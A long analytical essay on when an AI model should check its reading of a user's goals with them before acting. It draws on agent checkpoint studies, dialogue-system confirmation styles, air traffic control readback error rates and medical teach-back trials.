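The rule covers a single decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should stop and let the user check its work. They began by having eight people each supervise AI agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

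Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo everything from there. The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case its activity list gave July 4 as the start date while the screenshot showed July 9, so a readback based on that list would have been wrong too.

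Zhou and colleagues modeled this pattern. Each step has a probability of going right, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. For any two checkpoints, the model adds up the expected time to check the result, find the first error, and redo the work from that point. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but they leave less work to search and redo after an error.

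In a test of the schedule, 48 people recruited from a university community supervised a simulated agent with planted errors on shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did one task of each type with the model's checkpoints and a similar one with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

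Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, because by then the user had sat through several checks that found nothing.

The study measured execution errors and the time people spent on them, but did not test misread risk tolerance. The agent was told which item to buy and failed to buy it, and nobody lost money or files. Participants could also see whether a step was wrong, which is harder when the question is how much risk they meant to accept. The closest thing to a misread preference occurred in two of the first study's hotel bookings, where the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants had trouble saying whether that was an error.

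Some features of the test also favored frequent checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. The model's settings implied that the agent would finish a whole task without a mistake only about one time in three, in line with benchmarks for older language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The model also assumed that a user who inspects a wrong result always notices that it's wrong.

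The finding about early errors probably applies to consequence readbacks too. An assistant that misreads "some risk" makes its mistake before the first step, and every later step builds on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users a plan before the agent starts, because early errors often come from badly communicated goals. They also propose requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, because their model measures only time and would count a permanently deleted file as a few seconds of extra work.

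### Making the action reversible instead

The assistant could also skip the question and make sure the user can undo the result. This saves the user from reading anything when the assistant was right, which is most of the time if m is 10%.

To compare undo with a readback, let k be the burden of keeping the action reversible, n the chance that the user notices a misreading in time to reverse the action, and b the burden of reversing it. The average benefit of undo is m × n × (L − b) − k, and the average benefit of a readback is m × d × (L − r) − c − (1 − m) × f × r. Undo is the better choice when its average benefit is larger.

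Suppose deleting the wrong 40 files would cost the user $200, storing copies costs 10 cents, and restoring them takes $2 of the user's time. With the earlier numbers, a readback saves $5.84 on average. Keeping copies so the user can undo the deletion saves more if the user has more than a 30% chance of noticing the mistake in time.

A bin that empties after 30 days could easily fail this test, because someone who hasn't opened a file for two years is unlikely to miss it within a month. An archive with no expiry date would pass, since the user could still find their thesis drafts there three years later. The assistant could therefore move the 40 files to the archive without asking.

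Relying on undo works less well when it's expensive. For example, suppose a non-refundable ticket costs $400 and a refundable one costs $60 more. Even if the user always noticed a misreading in time, the refund would save only $40 on average (10% of $400), less than the extra $60. A readback would save about $13.

The investment mostly can't be undone, because selling the fund doesn't recover a loss, and the user may not realize that the assistant misread them until they have lost money. A sent email has the same problem, since the recipient may have read it before the sender notices the mistake.

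Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides whether to ask a question or act first. It lists several things the user might have meant, simulates how they would respond to a question or to a finished action, and picks the option with the higher net expected value. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Language models played the users, and wrong answers did no damage before they were corrected. The result therefore supports acting first when mistakes are easy to fix, but it doesn't extend to irreversible actions.

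In a separate test on household tasks, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6% better than one that always asked, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce a better result.

An assistant can also combine the two policies by doing only the part it can reverse. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The assistant cleaning the drive could delete the 260 files that have a backup and ask only about the other 40. If it can make those deletions reversible too, L falls to little more than the cost of restoring the files. Once L is below $33, the readback is no longer worth the interruption.

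### What a "yes" is worth

When the assistant does ask, the user will usually say yes. Imagine 1,000 readbacks with the illustrative numbers. The assistant has misread the user in 100 of them, and the user catches 35 and approves 65. Of the 900 correct readbacks, the user queries 45 and approves 855. That makes 920 approvals, and 65 of them are wrong:

65 / (65 + 855) = 7.1%

A yes therefore lowers the probability of a misreading from 10% to only about 7%. If users caught 90% of wrong readbacks, a yes would lower it to about 1%. If they objected equally often whether the readback was right or wrong, it would stay at 10% after a yes.

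An objection is stronger evidence of a misreading, but it's still ambiguous. Of the 80 objections, 35 follow a misreading and 45 are false alarms, so an objection raises the probability of a misreading to 44%. The assistant should ask what is wrong before it changes the plan.

Spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that give train times, had the same problem because they often misheard callers. They checked what they had heard in two ways. In explicit confirmation, the system asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the caller wants to go to Zutphen. In implicit confirmation, it mentions what it heard while asking for something else, as in "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" A caller who answers "Saturday" has apparently accepted Winsum. An assistant would be using implicit confirmation if it said, "I'm buying a fund that could be down $1,400 in a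 year. Which account should I use?"

Implicit confirmation is faster when the system is right. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end if nothing went wrong, but explicit confirmation if there was an error. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide from a speech software company, recommends explicit confirmation when the system has low confidence or can't undo the action. It warns that users may not notice an error in an implicit confirmation or know how to correct it.

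Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, used data from a system that guided 16 people through a virtual city to estimate how many syllables checking and misunderstanding each add to a dialogue. He counted syllables because dialogue length best predicted user satisfaction. A misheard destination added about 262 syllables. By his figures, the system should accept a destination without checking only if its confidence is at least 96%. It should never ask about a detail such as "two storey", which does little to narrow down where the user is.

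Users in Skantze's study corrected only 18% of wrong implicit confirmations. They also failed to confirm 33% of correct explicit ones, which the system then treated as wrong. That false alarm rate would raise the break-even loss in the example from $33 to about $48. The prompts were often a word or two, such as "Red?", and many users didn't realise the system was checking anything. A full sentence about losing $1,400 should work better, but these results are a good reason not to count silence as approval.

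Even explicit checks don't always get a clear answer. In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) analysed 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. When an explicit check contained an error, callers said "no" or an equivalent only 56.6% of the time. Others simply gave the correct information. The analysis left out callers who accepted a wrong result, so 56.6% isn't the rate at which callers caught errors. But the finding does show that an assistant should treat "$500 would be OK" as an objection to $1,400, even though it contains an "OK".

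The table shows how much depends on the detection rate when the other inputs stay the same. Without a readback, the average loss in the last column would be $200.

| Detection rate | Break-even loss | Chance of a misreading after a "yes" | Average loss that remains when a misreading costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $220 | 10% | $190 |
| 35% | $33 | 7% | $130 |
| 60% | $20 | 4% | $80 |
| 90% | $14 | 1% | $20 |

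When $2,000 is at stake, raising the detection rate from 35% to 90% would save the user about $110, while eliminating the cost of reading the readback would save $1 and eliminating false alarms would save 9 cents. Misreading users less often would also save a lot, but the assistant has to do that before it writes the readback. Once the user sees the readback, the detection rate matters most, and the 35% used here is an assumption. Air traffic control is a good place to look for a measured rate, because researchers can use recordings to count how many wrong readbacks the controllers corrected.

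## How often readback errors are caught in air traffic control

Air traffic facilities record their radio traffic, so researchers can count how many wrong readbacks controllers catch in ordinary work. They transcribe the recordings, compare each readback with the controller's instruction, and check whether the controller corrected any that differed. They count each uncorrected one as a hearback error.

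On a recording, a controller who notices a readback error but doesn't correct it sounds the same as one who missed it, so the share of errors corrected is a minimum for the share detected.

### What the recordings show

Several controllers handle each flight in turn. Ground controllers direct aircraft along the taxiways, and local controllers in the tower clear them to take off and land. Approach controllers handle the crowded airspace around large airports, and en route controllers handle the long stretch between airports.

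*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) summarises studies from earlier in the 1990s in which Cardosi and others analysed recordings. Pilots made readback errors in fewer than 1% of transmissions, or about one an hour on each frequency. En route controllers corrected 89% of the errors, local controllers 63%, approach controllers 60% and ground controllers 50%. The average was 66%.

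These percentages are based on small numbers because pilots make so few readback errors. For example, 48 hours of tape from ten towers contained 19 errors, and local controllers failed to correct seven of them.

More recent en route recordings look similar. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic from June 2016. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly. Eight of the nine errors were wrong radio frequencies. Controllers left two of the nine errors uncorrected, or 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%.

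The outlier is a study of approach control by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. They analysed 52 hours of tape recorded at five of the busiest US approach facilities between October 2003 and February 2004. About 6% of readbacks contained an error, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

The same team then applied its method to 51 hours of en route traffic from five centres in 2006. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) gives error rates for 3,799 readbacks but not how often the errors were corrected.

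| Recordings | Reported by | Readback errors | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1990s | Cardosi and colleagues | Under 1% | 11% |
| Local (tower), 1990s | Cardosi and colleagues | Under 1% | 37% |
| Approach, 1990s | Cardosi and colleagues | About 1% | 40% |
| Ground, 1990s | Cardosi and colleagues | Under 1% | 50% |
| Approach, 2003–04 | Prinzo and colleagues | 6% | 92% |
| En route, 2006 | Prinzo and colleagues | 4%, or 71% counting omissions | Not reported |
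| En route, 2016 | Lennertz and colleagues | 0.8% | 22% |

### Why 92% is probably too high

The reported share of errors that approach controllers missed rose from 40% to 92% in about ten years. Much of that rise probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error, because a real change that large is hard to believe.

Prinzo and colleagues scored each readback in the 2003–04 recordings against the FAA's official phraseology. If a controller assigned a speed of "one seven zero knots" and the pilot replied "seventy knots", they counted an error. But no airliner flies an approach at 70 knots, so the controller could fill in the missing digit. Omissions like this made up most of the errors, and controllers almost never corrected them.

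| Kind of error | Example | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Seventy knots" for 170 knots | 461 | 8 (2%) |
| Substitution | "Three one zero" for a heading of 210 | 243 | 46 (19%) |
| Transposition | Two waypoints in the wrong order | 19 | 4 (21%) |

When the researchers stopped counting most omissions as errors, the error rate fell from 6% to 1.3%, close to the rate in the 1990s. Under strict scoring by the official phraseology, 71% of readbacks in the 2006 en route recordings were faulty, but most of those pilots had just dropped a word, such as the "point" in a radio frequency. In 4% of readbacks the pilot got an item wrong or out of order, and even that figure includes slang such as "nineteen zip" for a frequency of 119.0.

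Controllers also leave some errors uncorrected on purpose. Researchers who sit beside them commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback. Controllers can see on radar whether the aircraft is doing what they asked, and each correction uses airtime that another pilot may need.

Still, this doesn't explain every uncorrected error. In 128 cases the pilot read back a wrong number, and controllers corrected 38 of them (30%), including 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies, 6 of 32 wrong headings and 4 of 13 wrong altitudes. A wrong altitude is more serious than a phraseology error, and it seems unlikely that controllers noticed all nine uncorrected altitudes and judged every one harmless.

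Traffic may explain part of the remaining difference, since the 2003–04 tapes cover only the busiest periods, while the earlier approach study also included moderate traffic. So approach controllers probably catch well over 8% of the readback errors that matter, but the rate could easily be below the 60% from the 1990s.

Anyone who measures how often users catch an assistant's misreadings faces the same choice about what to count. Suppose an assistant tells a user that they could be down $1,400, when the user had $1,300 in mind. If the user says yes, a strict scorer would record a missed error, though the user would probably consider the figure close enough.

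### Long messages

Pilots make more mistakes when controllers put more information in a message. In the 2003–04 recordings, the error rate was 3.8% for messages that covered one topic, such as a heading or a speed. It rose to 6.1% for two topics, 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four. In an earlier en route study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of all messages but accounted for 26% of the readback errors.

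The effect was much weaker in the towers, probably because pilots who know an airport can predict most of what the controller will say. Speaking speed also mattered in a laboratory study, where pilots read back incorrectly, or asked to hear again, 5% of instructions given at 156 words a minute and 12% at 210.

These figures describe mistakes by pilots, who have to remember the message while flying. Controllers are usually advised to include at most three or four items per message. That specific limit doesn't transfer to an assistant that writes, because users can reread text, but it may be a better guide for one that speaks.

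Length can also affect the person checking. Cardosi and colleagues quote a controller who told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to start a turn on leaving 3,000. The pilot read back "13" for the first altitude and "2" for the second. The controller and a trainee caught the wrong turning altitude but missed the 13.

A user could easily do the same with a long consequence readback, such as the one for the $10,000 fund. Someone who objects to one figure may stop checking the rest. After a correction, the assistant should restate the whole plan and not assume the user approved the parts they didn't mention.

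### What 386 incident reports add

Recordings rarely show why a controller missed an error, so Cardosi and colleagues analysed reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme through which pilots and controllers voluntarily report problems, usually their own mistakes. The 386 reports, from 1991 to 1996, described 407 communication errors. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read back the instruction wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In another 25%, the pilot gave no readback.

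In one case of a missing readback, a crew asked to fly directly to a navigation point and the controller replied "unable", but the captain heard "when able". The first officer answered with just the flight number, so the controller couldn't know that the captain had taken a refusal for permission. Similarly, if a user says "I'm OK with some risk" and an assistant replies "Got it", the user can't tell what the assistant understood.

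The most common contributing factors were similar call signs (15% of reports), pilots hearing what they expected to hear (13%) and controller workload (11%). These percentages aren't rates for ordinary flying, because people mostly report errors that had consequences. In recordings, pilots are less likely to read back altitudes incorrectly than anything else, but altitudes account for 47% of the uncorrected readback errors in the reports because a plane at the wrong altitude is worth reporting.

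Similar call signs mostly led pilots to accept instructions meant for another aircraft, and contributed to 54% of the 68 reports of that error. An assistant can have the same problem with two folders called "Thesis drafts" or two accounts at one bank. It helps to include a detail that distinguishes them, such as the date of the newest file or the last digits of the account number.

When workload was a factor, the controller was usually doing something else during the readback. One was briefing their replacement while a supervisor passed on a separate change. Cardosi and colleagues think it would be futile to tell controllers not to get distracted, because planning the next action while carrying out the current one is part of the job. Users of AI assistants have less reason to watch, since many delegated the task so they could do something else.

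Expectation affects both pilots and controllers. One crew had been told to expect runway 18R, and read back "Cleared for 18R" when the controller had apparently cleared them for 18L. They were all wearing headsets, and they all heard the runway they expected. Controllers expect readbacks to match the clearance, and they are nearly always right to, since more than 99% of readbacks are correct in most of these studies.

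If users behave the same way, they will check a more reliable assistant less carefully. Someone who has approved fifty accurate readbacks in a row has good reason to skim the next one. It isn't possible to tell from the reports how large this effect is, even for controllers. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that when an instruction differs from what a pilot expects, the controller should stress the difference, for example by saying "runway 23 right, that's 23 right." An assistant could do the same. If it usually buys low-risk funds, it could begin a readback with "This one is riskier than the last three."

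### When the controller gave the wrong instruction

In 73 of the reports, the controller gave the wrong instruction by mistake, the pilot read it back correctly, and the controller didn't notice the error. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "hearback error Type II", a category that also includes a few cases in which a pilot announced a plan that should have worried the controller. These errors made up 18% of the total, and about a third of them left aircraft closer together than the rules allow.

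One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050. Another ordered a right turn but meant left. A third gave one company's aircraft an altitude meant for another's, then typed the wrong altitude into the computer. Controllers are supposed to compare readbacks with their written notes, but this won't catch an error that is also in the notes.

A researcher who compares the words on a tape would mark all these readbacks correct, so the rates in the table above leave out this type of error. Researchers could identify one kind of slip in the 2003–04 recordings, a controller using the wrong call sign, and Prinzo and colleagues found 87 of these. Most did no harm, because the right pilot usually recognised the message and answered anyway. Pilots queried or corrected nine. Controllers corrected five, three of them after nobody had replied, so people seem to be poor at hearing their own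 slips.

Users misspeak too. Someone might type "clean up Documents" when they mean "Downloads", or say they could stand a 20% loss when they mean 2%. If the assistant replies "I'll clean up Documents", it has accurately read back the wrong instruction. The user may well approve it, because it matches what they remember typing or see further up the screen. The assistant can't find the error by rereading the conversation either, because the conversation contains the wrong word, just as the controller's computer contained the wrong altitude.

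A consequence readback should catch more errors, because it includes facts the user didn't supply. "I'd delete 300 files, including your 2025 tax return" can alert a user who meant the downloads folder. "You could be down $2,000" gives someone who meant 2% of $10,000 a second chance to notice the extra zero. Nobody has measured the effect of adding such facts in air traffic control, where readbacks aren't supposed to add anything.

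### Software that listens for errors

Since controllers miss some errors, researchers have tried to build software that compares each instruction with its readback and warns of a mismatch. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked ten retired controllers what such a system should look like. The controllers wanted a short version of the instruction and the readback, with the difference marked. They liked the idea of a short delay before any alert, in case the controller was already about to correct the pilot. They rejected a feature that would suggest what to say next, because it took too much of the decision away from the controller.

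Deciding which differences deserve an alert is difficult because most acceptable readbacks differ from the instruction in some way. In one exchange at New York's JFK airport, a pilot left out the direction of a turn and the controller didn't object, possibly because there was only one sensible way to turn.

Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, found that comparing the words of the instruction with those of the readback worked very badly. For example, "nineteen eight" is an acceptable readback of "one one nine decimal eight". They therefore designed software that converts both messages into a standard form, with the aircraft, the type of instruction and the value, before comparing them.

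The project aimed to detect at least 50% of readback errors while keeping false alarms to about 10%, which the researchers considered beyond the speech recognition available at the time. The 10% limit is stricter than it sounds because it's a share of the alarms, not of the correct readbacks. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 readbacks are wrong and the software catches 50 of them. If one alarm in ten may be false, the software can raise about six false alarms among the 9,900 correct readbacks, or about 0.06% of them.

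At a false alarm rate of 5%, the software would raise 495 false alarms alongside the 50 real ones, and controllers would soon ignore it. An early version of the MITRE system had this problem. Helmke and colleagues calculate from its recognition rates that it would have flagged about 10% of readbacks when only 2% were wrong, so more than 80% of its alarms would have been false.

Software that catches half of the errors can add to what the controller already catches. If approach controllers catch 60% and the software catches half of what they miss, together they catch 80%. The gain would be smaller if both tend to miss the same errors, for instance because the radio is noisy.

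A developer could build a similar check for an assistant. Software could compare the readback with the order the assistant is about to place, and block the order if the user approved a possible loss of $1,400 but the fund could easily lose $4,000. This would be easier than checking pilots' spoken readbacks, because the assistant's readback and order are already text or data. But the software couldn't tell whether either one matched what the user meant.

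### From altitudes to "some risk"

Aviation readbacks are easy to check because pilots repeat instructions almost word for word, in a fixed vocabulary, to a trained controller who knows what the answer should be. An assistant that repeated "some risk" word for word would pass the same check, but the user would have confirmed the words without confirming what they mean.

Pilots and controllers also misunderstand each other's meaning, usually when one of them leaves out a unit. Cardosi and colleagues describe a controller who told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from a heading of 310 degrees to 270. But the pilot was leaving 31,000 feet for 27,000, and the aircraft descended too close to other traffic.

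Both had the right number. Similarly, a user and an assistant could agree on "20%" while one means a one-in-five chance of losing anything and the other means a fall of one-fifth in value. A readback that gives both the chance and the dollar amount makes this misunderstanding less likely.

Controllers who miss a readback error can still catch the mistake by watching the aircraft, which is one reason uncorrected errors seldom end badly. Chen and colleagues estimate that US towers have one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. They assume one readback error an hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, with 40% uncorrected, and divide by the 129 incursions they attribute to these errors over six years. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the typical missed readback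 to be dangerous. A user who approves the permanent deletion of 40 files has nothing like a radar display to show them the mistake while they can still fix it.

The detection rates in these studies vary too widely to supply a single figure for the cost rule. A rate of 8% would put the break-even loss at about $140, and 89% would put it at $14. A user might also catch fewer errors than a controller, because they have no training and may have no figure in mind. But they might catch more, because they can read at their own pace, aren't directing a dozen aircraft, and have their own money at stake.

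Researchers can use radio tapes to check a pilot's readback against the controller's instruction. Recordings of people using assistants wouldn't be enough to measure how often users catch an assistant's errors. To score a user's reply to "You could be down $1,400", a researcher would need to know how much that user had meant to risk before the assistant mentioned a number.

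## What clinical trials of teach-back and repeat-back measured

Medical researchers can measure understanding more easily, because they know what a patient should have learned and can test it. In a typical trial of teach-back, one group of patients restates what a clinician has told them, another group doesn't, and the researchers compare the two.

These trials tested whether patients understood clinicians, not the reverse, so they can't show whether users would catch an assistant's misreadings. They are more useful for judging how much a correct restatement proves and how long restating takes.

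### A script for teach-back

Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, wrote a complete script and tried it in a role-play. Student doctors played surgeons and explained the risks and benefits of gallbladder removal to 34 volunteers, who played patients. With half of the volunteers, the surgeon then invited questions and asked for consent. With the other half, the surgeon went through these steps:

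1. The surgeon says they want to make sure they explained things well, and asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words.
2. The patient does so while the surgeon listens.
3. The surgeon goes over the key points and corrects any specific mistakes.
4. The surgeon asks the patient to restate everything again.
5. The surgeon clears up any remaining misunderstandings and asks for consent.

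The second restatement checks whether the correction worked. *Teach-back*, a review of 20 studies by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), includes one in which 42 hospital patients with lung disease learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round all 42 did. An assistant that has corrected a user's misunderstanding has the same reason to check again.

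In the role-play, the teach-back group scored an average of 8.35 out of 10 on a quiz, against 7.38 for the other group. The teach-back conversations took about two and a half minutes longer. Only five of the 34 volunteers, all in the teach-back group, knew that diarrhea or other changes in stools are common after the operation. The other 12 people in the teach-back group got the question wrong after restating the facts twice.

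The researchers told every volunteer to consent when the surgeon asked, so the study couldn't show whether better understanding would change anyone's decision. That question matters most for an assistant waiting for approval.

### Repeat-back before surgery

The most relevant trial with real patients took place in seven US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues randomly assigned 575 patients awaiting elective surgery to one of two versions of the VA's computerised consent process. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that 276 patients used a version with a step called repeat-back, which required them to put the form's key elements into their own words satisfactorily before they could sign.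 The other 299 patients signed without this step.

Patients in both groups then took a test about their own operation. The repeat-back group averaged 71.4% and the others 68.2%, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The tests had 23 to 26 questions, so the repeat-back group averaged less than one extra correct answer. The biggest gain was among patients having surgery on an artery in the neck, who scored 73.4% with repeat-back and 67.7% without it. Repeat-back added 2.6 minutes to the consent process.

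Patients in the repeat-back group had to give a satisfactory restatement before they could sign, yet they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong soon afterwards. A restatement can satisfy the listener and still leave out a lot. A user could correctly tell an assistant "I might be down $1,400" without understanding that the loss has no cap.

Prochazka and colleagues looked at whether repeat-back annoyed patients, and it apparently didn't. In the repeat-back group, 90% strongly agreed that they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% of the other patients. Patients in the repeat-back group were more likely to strongly agree that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery (80% against 69%), but this was the only clear difference among seven comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

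Similar shares of the two groups, 69% and 67%, also strongly agreed that the consent was easy to understand. If the small gain in test scores is real, patients didn't notice it. Asking users whether a readback was clear would similarly be a poor test of whether they understood it.

Doctors in the trial were neutral to slightly favorable about repeat-back. Outside the trial, American Medical News (2007) reported that VA physicians and hospitals had mixed responses to the consent program. Dr. Fox told the paper that doctors who already took time to inform patients found the program made their job easier, while those who hadn't might see it as a burden.

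### What the reviews found

Reviews often describe teach-back more favourably than the VA result would justify. Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and reported that teach-back was effective in 19. But only nine of the studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated four of the 20 as high quality, nine as moderate and seven as weak.

The count of 19 also combines very different outcomes. In one Iranian study, women with breast cancer attended eight to 11 education sessions, each up to two hours long, that included teach-back. They then scored much higher than a control group on a happiness questionnaire. It's hard to credit this difference to the restating, or to see what it implies for a user who spends ten seconds on a readback.

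Studies in emergency departments are closer to the assistant's case, because patients have to take in a few instructions quickly before they leave. In one study of 209 patients, those who did teach-back recalled 82.1% of their discharge instructions, compared with 70.0% for those who didn't. In a randomised trial of 408 patients who had trouble understanding health information, teach-back improved their understanding of their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions, but did not improve their satisfaction.

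In a study of 171 people with diabetes, adding teach-back to an education program improved recall immediately afterwards but made no difference two weeks later. Forgetting matters little for deleted files, since the user only has to understand the readback when they approve it. It matters more for the $10,000 investment, because someone who understood in December that they could be down $1,400 may have forgotten by June, when the fund has fallen and they are deciding whether to sell.

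The best results come from studies of parents giving medicine to children. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. Three of the trials, led by Yin, Li and Carroll, dealt with liquid medicines.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | With teach-back and other aids | Standard care |
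|---|---|---|---|
| Yin, daily medicines | Doses more than 20% off | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Yin, medicines taken as needed | Doses more than 20% off | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Carroll | Any dosing error at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Li | Parents who knew a safe dose | 71% | 45% |

These are large effects, but teach-back was only one part of each program. The parents also received some mix of plain-language instructions, pictures, demonstrations and standard dosing syringes. A parent given a marked syringe might well measure the dose correctly without having restated the instructions. Li's result is also less reliable because the researchers could follow up only 35 of 66 parents in the teach-back group, compared with 62 of 83 in the other group.

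One of the nine trials isolated the effect of teach-back. Chen and colleagues showed 85 caregivers pictures of how much fluoride toothpaste to use for a young child, and asked some of them to do teach-back as well. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). In another of the trials, mothers of children with diabetes did about as well after a multimedia lesson as after teach-back.

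Şenol and colleagues have moderate confidence in the effect of these combined programs on dosing errors, and low or very low confidence in the effects on every other outcome. They judged none of the 14 results they assessed to be at low risk of bias. They also describe a recent meta-analysis of trials with adult patients and their carers, which found no consistent effect on knowledge. It found that patients became more confident and followed health advice better, but with low or very low certainty.

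Researchers often don't report exactly what staff did. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that clearly described structured training for the people delivering teach-back. When a study finds no effect, it can be hard to tell whether teach-back didn't work or nurses skipped it and just asked "Does that make sense?"

### Read-back between hospital staff

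Hospital staff also read back messages to one another, and here the roles match the assistant's.

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three health care organisations. When laboratory staff telephoned an urgent test result, they asked the person who answered to repeat it. In 822 calls, they detected and corrected 29 errors (3.5%). Doctors made six errors in 95 calls.

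Asking for the repeat and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about three hours over the 822 calls. That is six minutes for each error caught. Six minutes is worth spending to correct a critical test result, but it would not be worthwhile if most of the errors were trivial, and the published summary doesn't include their severity.

The 3.5% is also a minimum, because the 29 errors are only the ones that laboratory staff noticed. Without recordings like those from air traffic control, the study can't show what share of errors they caught.

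Read-back also seemed to help with spoken orders. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, senior doctors on ward rounds called out orders and residents typed them into a computer. According to HealthDay's *Repeat After Me* (2006), errors fell from 9.1% of spoken orders to zero when residents began to read each order back before typing it. The pediatrician who led the study said it was small. Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. For example, a hospital that found none in 100 orders could still have a true rate of about 3%.

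These checks work well on numbers and drug names, but repeating a name doesn't reveal what the drug will do. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn while the hospital pharmacy was closed overnight. The next day the pharmacy pointed out that Zosyn is derived from penicillin, and the staff stopped it, presumably because the patient was allergic. The patient was not harmed. Reading back "Zosyn" correctly would not have caught the problem, but reading back "Zosyn, which is a type of penicillin" might have made somebody check the chart. A consequence readback adds the same kind of fact.

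Reading back can become routine for staff. *Critical insights* cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 staff at a public hospital, who tended to agree that readbacks reduce errors but also tended to see lack of time as a barrier, nurses most of all. Many had trouble deciding which messages should need a readback, the problem that the cost rule is meant to solve for an assistant.

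### How often clinicians misjudge what patients want

A closer medical parallel would be a doctor who tells a patient "I think you'd accept more pain for a better chance of walking again" and waits to see whether the patient disagrees. Researchers have studied the first step by measuring how often clinicians misjudge patients' preferences.

*Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* summarises several studies of how much say cancer patients want in their treatment. Clinicians' impressions did not match patients' preferences in about 58% of cases. In one study of women with breast cancer, 22% wanted to make the decision themselves, 44% wanted to share it and 34% wanted the clinician to decide. A clinician who assumed that all of these women wanted to share the decision would have been wrong about 56% of them. The comparison is rough because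 the 58% comes from more than one study, but it suggests that clinicians' impressions of individual patients added very little accuracy.

The problem extends beyond cancer. *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* cites systematic reviews in which most studies found a gap between what patients preferred and what physicians thought they preferred. For most conditions, physicians underestimated how much treatment features affected patients' choices. For diabetes drugs, patients and physicians largely agreed on which benefits mattered but ranked them differently.

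The earlier examples' assumption that an assistant has a 10% chance of misreading a user could therefore be optimistic. A clinician has usually met the patient and has some training in what to ask, while the assistant may have only one sentence to go on. But how involved someone wants to be isn't the same as how much risk they will accept, and an assistant may have a long record of the user's past choices. If the rate were 58%, and users caught 35% of misreadings, almost half of their approvals would follow a misreading.

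These studies compared clinicians' beliefs with patients' answers. They didn't test how often patients would correct a clinician who stated those beliefs to them, so they support the need for a readback but don't show that it would work. That is a significant gap, because patients may be reluctant to contradict a doctor. Users might find it easier to contradict software, or they might assume the software has worked out something they haven't.

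Some users may not want a readback at all. About a third of the women in the breast cancer research preferred to leave the decision to their clinician. A user who feels the same way about their savings may find approving a figure tiresome and may approve whatever they see.

### Should the user do the restating?

An assistant could use teach-back more directly by describing what might happen, asking the user to restate the consequences in their own words, and comparing their answer with its plan.

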